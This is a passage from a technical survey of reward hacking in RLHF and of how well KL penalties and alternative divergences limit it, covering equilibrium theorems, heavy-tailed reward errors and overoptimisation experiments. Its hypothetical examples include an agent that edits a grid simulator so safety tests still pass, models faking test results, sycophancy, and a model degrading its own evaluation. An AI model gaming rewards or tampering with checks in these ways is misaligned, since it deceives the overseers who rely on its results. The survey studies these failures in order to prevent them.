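This stark result depends on the two tasks competing fully for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general rule, which for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk comes to

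$$\text{best bonus} = B_1 - s\,B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of slightly more measured and unmeasured work, and $s$ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If both values are 1 and $s$ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If $s$ is 1, it is zero. If the tasks support each other, so that teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, $s$ is negative and the employer should pay a bonus of more than 1.

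When tasks compete for a worker's effort, rewarding the ones that are easy to measure leads the worker to neglect the others. The usual remedy is to weaken the incentive rather than remove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting competing activities, or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A stronger KL penalty in RLHF is comparable to a smaller bonus, since both weaken the incentive to optimize an imperfect measure.

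### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explicitly compared designing rewards for AI to drafting contracts, because in both cases people can't fully write down what they want. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned this comparison into a theorem about AI training. The theorem rests on four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher should deny: an output has more than one quality, the evaluation covers only some of those qualities, the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the model's effort is finite.

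The theorem also needs a description of behaviour. Wang and Huang assume that the model divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. A quality's effective weight in that sum depends on whether the evaluation covers it:

$$\text{covered: } (1-\lambda)\,w_i + \lambda\, r_i \qquad\qquad \text{not covered: } (1-\lambda)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the designer values quality $i$, and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward. The gap parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the model behaves almost as the designer wants, and near 1 it responds almost entirely to the reward. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation.

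Suppose an answer has two qualities, accuracy and polish, and the designer gives each a weight of 1. The reward covers only polish, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The best split for the designer is half and half, which gives a value of $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.414. With a gap parameter of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for polish and 0.5 for accuracy. Effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.25, so polish gets 0.8 of it.

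| Gap parameter | Effort on polish | Effort on accuracy | Value to designer | Loss compared with best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that there is always some loss. A quality outside the evaluation keeps only a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, while every covered quality keeps more, so effort shifts away from the uncovered qualities relative to the best split. Because of diminishing returns, only one split is best, and any other is worse. But the theorem applies to all three rows of the table, whether the loss is 0.1% or 23%, and a developer would have to measure the gap parameter to know which figure is closer to the truth.

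Wang and Huang also offer an index for predicting which qualities a model will overproduce, which divides each quality's effective weight by its true weight. This could be useful because developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to a given trait. If a reward model overweights pleasing the user relative to being accurate, the index correctly predicts sycophancy. But Wang and Huang go too far in treating 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little. If the reward weight on polish in the example were 0.9 and the gap parameter 0.5, the index for polish would be 0.95, yet polish would still get 78% of the effort instead of half. How a quality's index compares with those of other qualities matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

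### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang's second theorem concerns agents. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the model used it correctly. They add a fifth assumption, that some fraction $\alpha$ of all pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the model passed the results of a search correctly into a spreadsheet. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least

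$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If checking each quality takes at least some fixed amount of resources, and the resources spent on evaluation grow more slowly than $T^2$, the share of qualities checked tends to zero.

Suppose every pair of tools matters and a developer can run only five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 qualities and 50 checks, so coverage is 91%. With 100 tools there are 5,050 qualities and 500 checks, so coverage drops to 10%. If only one pair in ten matters, coverage at 100 tools is still 84%, and it falls to 10% only at about 1,000 tools. In both cases coverage approaches zero as tools are added, but it may not get close in any system that a developer plans to build.

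The assumption about spending is plausible but may not always hold. Wang and Huang argue that connecting a new tool costs roughly the same each time, but checking it against all the existing tools costs more as their number grows, so a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools must eventually fall short. This argument is about typical costs and isn't backed by spending data. It also assumes that each quality requires separate spending, but one test of a finished spreadsheet might catch errors in dozens of handovers between tools.

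Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that an overall score is a single number, so it controls only one direction of improvement and leaves the others free. But in their model the designer's goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities. A score equal to that sum would lead to the best split of effort with no loss. A real overall score has the wrong weights, and the damage depends on how wrong they are. The same counterargument applies to the proxy compression hypothesis of Wang and colleagues.

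The argument that low coverage leads to large losses is also weak. Wang and Huang cite their first theorem to support the claim that distortion must rise as coverage falls, but the theorem shows only that there is some loss. If the worked example is extended to many equally valued qualities, with a gap parameter of 0.9, the loss rises from 23% when the evaluation covers half of them to 42% when it covers a tenth. It then falls to 23% at 1% coverage and 4% at 0.1%. When the reward covers almost nothing, nearly all qualities have the same reduced weight, so effort spreads almost evenly again.

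That isn't much comfort, because a developer might put the same total reward on fewer and fewer qualities, and the loss would then keep rising, to about 89% at 1% coverage. Either outcome is consistent with the theorem.

Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving one model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that aren't normally evaluated. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, ran a related experiment on models that are now fairly old. By default, the models took a shortcut every time they were asked to open files one at a time, but removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance to 75%. They kept audit trails as instructed 97% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to what training rewards. That fits the theory, but it is an inference, because commercial developers mostly keep those rewards private. The experiment also removed specific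 tools and didn't vary the number of tools in general.

### Unavoidable error and tolerable error

A defender of RLHF can accept all of these theorems, because an error that never disappears may still be small enough to tolerate. In Wang and Huang's model, a more capable system with the same gap parameter doesn't lose a larger share of the possible value. With a parameter of 0.5, raising total effort from 1 to 100 increases the value to the designer tenfold, from 1.34 to 13.4, while the best possible value rises from 1.41 to 14.1. The loss is 5% in both cases.

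Some researchers define reward hacking in a way that tolerates some exploitation of the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy it started from. On that definition, a model that pads its recipes but gives much better advice than before isn't hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this weaker sense, a guarantee that is impossible under the strict definition. But under the looser definition, a model that became much more helpful and began to fake the occasional test result wouldn't be hacking either, provided its true reward was still higher overall than the base policy's.

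Another approach is to limit the size of the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that if the proxy's error has a known ceiling at each distance from the base policy, then limiting the distance also limits how much the proxy can overstate the true reward. For example, if the error can't exceed 0.2 points anywhere within the allowed distance, a policy that scores 5 has a true reward of at least 4.8. The proof takes one line, but finding a ceiling that holds for a real reward model is an unsolved empirical problem, and it is up to RLHF's defenders to solve it.

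To show more than that some reward hacking will always remain, critics have to show that the losses are serious and that they grow with capability faster than developers can improve their safeguards. Wang and Huang conjecture that below some capability threshold, a model puts all its effort into its work, though it favours whatever the evaluation covers. Above the threshold, further work brings such small returns that the model gains more by making its output harder to evaluate, and extra capability could then leave the designer worse off. They present this as unproven because it depends on assumptions about how easily a model can degrade its own evaluation.

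Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most direct attempt to prove that severe harm follows, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They acknowledge that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually patch a given fault. They are concerned about an agent capable enough to find the best way to maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. In their example, an agent runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent couldn't do this, and one acting at random would do little harm.

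Marklund and colleagues prove that, to keep such an agent safe, the reward must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose maximising a random reward yields a value of about 0.01, the threshold for safety is 0.5, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable. The formula then requires at least 2.3 billion bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, and Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs. But a reward model usually starts from a language model whose training text already contains a lot of information about what people value.

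The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences are far more regular than either version assumes. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another, so a reward model may need much less information than the theorem implies. How much less is unknown, and the theorem doesn't establish how capable an agent must be before it becomes dangerous.

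Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can convey only a little information, some proxy exists that improves on the starting point, provided the agent optimises it only weakly, which their proof ensures with a KL penalty. The penalty works in principle with a well-chosen proxy and a suitable strength, but a developer with an ordinary reward model needs to know how much protection a given limit on KL divergence provides. That depends partly on whether the reward model makes enormous errors on a few rare responses.

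## What can a KL penalty guarantee?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy's probabilities can shift, but not how bad the newly favoured responses can be. To guarantee quality, a developer must also know something about the reward model's errors, such as how large they get on rare responses and whether they are related to true quality. Under favourable assumptions, the penalty makes it safe to train on a flawed reward, but under others, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the model it started from, and be no better than that model.

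### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, use the formula to rewrite the objective:

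$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy responds to a prompt with an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 9% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 6. The first two match their gold rewards, but the exploit is worthless, so its gold reward is 0.

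| Beta | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 77% | 13% | 10% | 0.17 | 1.65 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 34% | 9% | 56% | 1.95 | 3.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99% | 4.53 | 5.97 | 0.01 |

A strong penalty keeps the exploit rare, but it also prevents most of the possible improvement. Even the best setting, with beta near 10, raises the average gold reward by only about 0.002. This happens because the optimal policy depends only on how likely each answer was before training and how highly it scored. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, shows that the ratio of two outputs' probabilities after training is their ratio before training times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference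 between their scores. If a good answer and a bad one with a higher score started out equally likely, the bad one will be more likely after training at any beta.

A developer can also weaken the penalty without changing beta by periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of this have the same optimum as one run with the penalty cut to $\beta/k$. In the example, four rounds at a beta of 4 would raise the exploit rate from 1% to 56%. In the paper's experiments, however, true reward was higher with these resets than without them, which suggests that the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

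### When an enormous score costs almost nothing

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a limit on KL divergence is enough when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and show that the answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. A tail is heavy, as for personal fortunes, if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$. Otherwise it is light, as for human heights.

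Suppose scores are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^2$ chance that a response scores above $t$, for any $t$ of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and the average among responses scoring above $t$ is $2t$. Now suppose a policy raises the chance of scoring above some high threshold $t$ to $10/t$, but keeps the relative probabilities of the responses within each side of the threshold the same.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
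|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | About 20 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 20 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 0.00015 |

The gain is about $10/t$ times $2t$, which is 20 at every threshold. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose, or $(10/t)\log(10t)$. The logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises. Replacing the 10 with 10,000 would make the gain a thousand times larger, and the divergence would still shrink towards zero at high enough thresholds. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy tail. For any proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward while staying within the limit. They extend the proof to language models that write one token at a time.

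The trick fails when the tail is light. If the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising that chance to $10/t$ multiplies it by a factor whose logarithm is about $t$. The KL divergence is then about 10 nats at any high threshold, for a gain of about 10 points.

If true quality has a light tail, a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher average quality. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can therefore get an unlimited proxy reward without any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The name can mislead, because 99,999 responses in 100,000 in the last row of the table come from the same range as before. The average harm is therefore small unless the rare exploits are disastrous, as they might be for an agent that controls something important.

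The favourable case requires the reward model's errors to be light-tailed and independent of response quality. The factor $e^{(\text{quality}+\text{error})/\beta}$ then splits into one part that depends on quality and another that depends on error. Training still favours overrated responses, but they are no worse than others on average, so quality rises as much as it would have under the true reward with the same $\beta$. If quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training raises its average to $1/\beta$, which is 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the errors follow the same distribution, the proxy reward rises twice as far, so half of the gain the developer measures is real.

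Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality again follows a bell curve, but the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors there have a variance of 4 and average out to zero at every level of quality. The tails are light, yet the very highest scores almost always belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors. Selecting harder therefore can't raise average quality without limit. (They give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1. Either way, it stops rising.)

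### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for the strings that Starling scored highest. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was nothing like the theorem's exploit, which gains a large reward with a small KL divergence.

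This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models were small and old, and no search could cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. But a language model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice only if that maximum is very high and scores become rare only slowly as they approach it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, although a cap can introduce errors of its own. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. They also note that training may never find the exploiting policies they prove exist.

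Independence looks like the less plausible assumption. Experiments had already found overoptimisation in reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. The three-answer example shows how overoptimisation can happen without extreme scores. No score exceeds 6, yet the exploit becomes the dominant answer at a KL divergence of about 2 nats. Light tails rule out exploits that need almost no KL divergence, but ordinary ones may still be possible under the penalty.

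### Charging more for rare responses

One proposed repair replaces or supplements KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, while KL divergence takes its logarithm, so chi-squared divergence rises far more when a very rare response becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, the 20-point gain corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 100 at every threshold in the table, while the KL divergence shrinks to almost zero.

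Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a reason to prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses should have a small average error on those responses. They prove that its average error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly that error times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence offers no comparable guarantee. Under the chi-squared bound, an average error of 0.1 could grow to about 0.2 at a divergence of 3, and to about 1 at a divergence of 99.

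With a chi-squared penalty of $\beta/2$ times the divergence, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises linearly with the reward, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. In the three-answer example at a beta of 1, the exploit gets 5.9% of the probability instead of 56%, and the average gold reward rises from 1.08 to 1.11. Beta means different things under the two penalties, and comparing them at the same beta favors chi-squared. But a KL penalty strong enough to hold the exploit to 5.9% leaves the average gold reward at 1.06, which is worse than before training.

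Huang and colleagues combine both penalties in a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses are well represented in the data. In one of their examples, a safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1 and another is worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which one is good. If it does, a KL-anchored policy with a beta of 0.1 gives the worthless answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% under the combined penalty.

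The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward, that the model can represent the ideal policy, and that the compared responses came from the reference policy. The error bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. If $R$ is 5, that factor is about 22,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how errors shrink with more data than for certifying a particular model. It covers only errors from limited data. If raters consistently prefer padded answers, the "true reward" in the proof includes that preference.

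The assumption about where responses came from often fails, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. UltraFeedback, a common dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and a developer training a smaller model can't calculate how likely GPT-4 was to write its responses. Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses that all of them find likely. This removes the need to know the source, but their proof covers only a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses.

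Other work changes the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related family of measures, and proves that capping this divergence limits the proxy reward even under some heavy tails. The theorem does not cover tails as heavy as $1/t^2$. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, and reports that training then needs no KL penalty. If that result holds more widely, distance from the reference policy is a poor sign of reward hacking once the worst overestimates are gone.

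### Comparing outcomes as well as actions

Small changes to each of an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the states it reaches. *Correlated Proxies* shows this in a simulator where an AI system gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and a proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original policy action by action, but patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore proposes penalising differences between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions each policy encounters over time.

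Suppose the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of $\rho$ across the situations that the original policy encounters. If we measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy, then

$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the gold reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the proxy gain were only 0.5, the right-hand side would be negative and the theorem would guarantee no improvement. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.17. For the policy trained with a chi-squared penalty at a beta of 1, the theorem guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.014 points, and the actual gain is 0.029. For the KL-trained policy at the same beta, it guarantees no gain, and the gold reward halves.

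This guarantee is more useful than one that assumes the reward model is nearly right everywhere, because it allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations the original policy rarely meets. But a developer needs a trusted measure of quality to estimate the correlation. The paper also proves that in some cases no policy would raise the lower bound above zero, even though both rewards could improve.

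In the insulin simulator, the original policy had a true reward of about −72,600. The best KL penalty on actions left it at −73,400, while the best chi-squared penalty on states and actions improved it to −47,600. Comparing states makes no difference for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, because it has no later states to drift into. Switching from KL to chi-squared in the paper's RLHF experiment raised the true reward from 16.81 to 16.94, but results under KL varied by 0.27 between runs. The case for comparing states is therefore strongest for agents, where several developers have dropped the KL penalty. Comparing states doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem on its own, because KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to states, as Kwa and colleagues note.

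*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a newer study of simulated robots, also raises doubts about how much the choice of divergence matters. Its planner generated 256 candidate plans and favoured those that a learned reward model scored highly. At equal distances from the original mix of plans, KL and chi-squared weighting gave similar true performance, so chi-squared helped mainly by staying closer to that mix. Bakshi and Bose also prove that nobody can certify an improvement unless the learned score correlates positively with true performance among the planner's own candidates. Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal when this correlation was weak. One reward model ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true performance on the planner's candidates.

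Bakshi and Bose used 100 further comparisons to decide how far the planner should trust its reward model. The robot opened a drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training data made these comparisons, and in all 10 when someone else did. The experiments are small, but they illustrate the general point that a developer can't set the right penalty using feedback that shares the reward model's mistakes.

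### Reward error and the strength of the penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., Apple, 2026) compares the best policy for a proxy reward with the best policy for the gold reward at the same beta. Its exact formula for the gap in gold reward contains a factor of $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ for each response. In the three-answer example, the exploit's error is 6, so lowering beta from 4 to 1 raises its factor from about 4.5 to about 400 and widens the gap from 0.03 to 0.68.

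They also derive an upper limit on the gap. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}\times\text{spread of gold rewards}\times\text{typical reward error}$$

where the spread is a standard deviation and the typical error is a root mean square, both measured on the reference policy's responses. Suppose $B$ is 1, the spread is 0.5 and the typical error is 0.1. At a beta of 1, the gap can't exceed 0.37. At a beta of 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 5.5, which is useless because two rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. The guarantee therefore gives out when the developer starts to optimise hard.

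The upper limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues place on the gap grows with reward error and as the penalty weakens. They conclude that the gap itself does too, but it can also shrink. If a reward model scores many responses wrongly but still ranks the best one first, weakening the penalty moves both policies towards that response, and the gap eventually disappears. A weak penalty is dangerous when the top-scoring response is overrated.

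A reward model can fit the comparisons well and still have a large error. Suppose raters compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding 5 points to every refusal's score wouldn't change any predicted choice, because the predictions depend only on score differences within each group. The reward model would look just as accurate, but training would push the policy towards refusing. Comparing refusals with helpful answers would reveal the error.

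All these formulas describe the best possible policy for a given penalty, and real training falls short of it. In Apple's safety experiment, the highest possible gain in proxy reward within the range of KL divergence studied was 2.76. Generating up to 10,000 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one gained 2.72. The best runs of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, gained only 2.08 and 2.12. A bound on the gold reward of the ideal policy therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the policy that training produces.

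## How well does KL anchoring work in training?

When a learned model supplies the reward, a KL penalty usually gives better results than no restraint. But it works mainly by keeping training from going too far, and several newer methods do better. Since 2025 many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, but mostly for tasks that an automatic check can grade, so this is weak evidence on whether RLHF needs an anchor.

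### How the gold reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

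They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Picking favourites also shifts the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell, along curves that depend on $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

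$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast optimisation increases it at first, and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With made-up coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt:

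| Responses sampled | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a policy can go far past the point where its gain peaks. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats with a gain of 0.90, then falls back to zero at about 150 nats.

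Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Gold rewards improved with larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

The experiment also offers weak evidence against the claim that stronger models hack more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. But the researchers tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

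### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given distance from the initial policy but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between them widened. A penalised run settled at a distance that an unpenalised run passed through on its way to overoptimisation, so they call the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". They ran all their other experiments without the penalty.

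Stopping at the right moment is still valuable, but finding it takes the same trusted measure of quality as choosing beta.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose for a training run. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, slowed the policy's drift from the starting model because it limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version.

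Their formula suggests that fresh feedback would help more than a penalty. If a developer trains a new reward model at each of $k$ equal stages, and the coefficients stay the same, the gold reward at distance $d$ rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the reinforcement learning example, four stages would raise the gain at 20 nats from 0.90 to about 2.1. They did not test this prediction, which depends on simplifying assumptions.

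Later results suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions. They searched for the best strength of each method and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, which is how often a judge (GPT-4.1 Nano) preferred the model's response to a reference response.

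| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points to runs that already stopped early, which suggests it is more than a form of early stopping. This result may differ from that of Gao and colleagues because of the settings they warned about, or because the newer experiments used a variant of GRPO instead of PPO.

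Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at every size. It penalises the policy when a small change in its parameters would change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sensitive in this way, such as strange formatting that earns a high score only when it is exactly right. A good answer should keep most of its score if the wording changes slightly. The method can therefore let a policy move far from its starting point, as long as the reward stays smooth there.

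The method's advantage over KL was largest when the reward model was weak. But the supporting proof covers continuous actions, not text, and the paper acknowledges that the method might favour a reward-model error that is broad and flat. A bias toward long answers could be such an error, since a long answer that loses a few words is still long and still scores well.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

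In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta.

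GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. When the anchoring was loose, the policies often performed best after seeing only 25% of the training data, so even one full pass through the data can be too much training.

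The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO. This is again the opposite of what the growth claim predicts, but here the policy and its implicit reward grow together, so a larger model also has a better reward to optimise.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted how much more likely training had made it. Length was a better predictor in small models and in tightly anchored ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, mainly learns the simplest pattern in the data. Anchoring might therefore reduce the total amount of change but make padding a larger share of it.

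### Repairing the reward instead

*ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, compares many training settings by the quality they achieve at each response length. A stronger KL penalty kept responses short but also lowered quality, because the policy stayed closer to the starting model. When the reward was clipped to a fixed range, the strength of the penalty made little difference to quality at lengths near the starting model's.

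The paper's remedy is a reward model with two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with response length and the other not to, and the policy learns only from the second. This gave better quality at a given length than tuning the KL penalty or subtracting from the reward for each token.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, got the opposite result. When they strengthened the penalty by raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate improved. The hump-shaped curve can explain both findings. A stronger anchor pulls a policy back towards better responses if it has passed the peak, but keeps it from reaching the peak if it hasn't got there yet.

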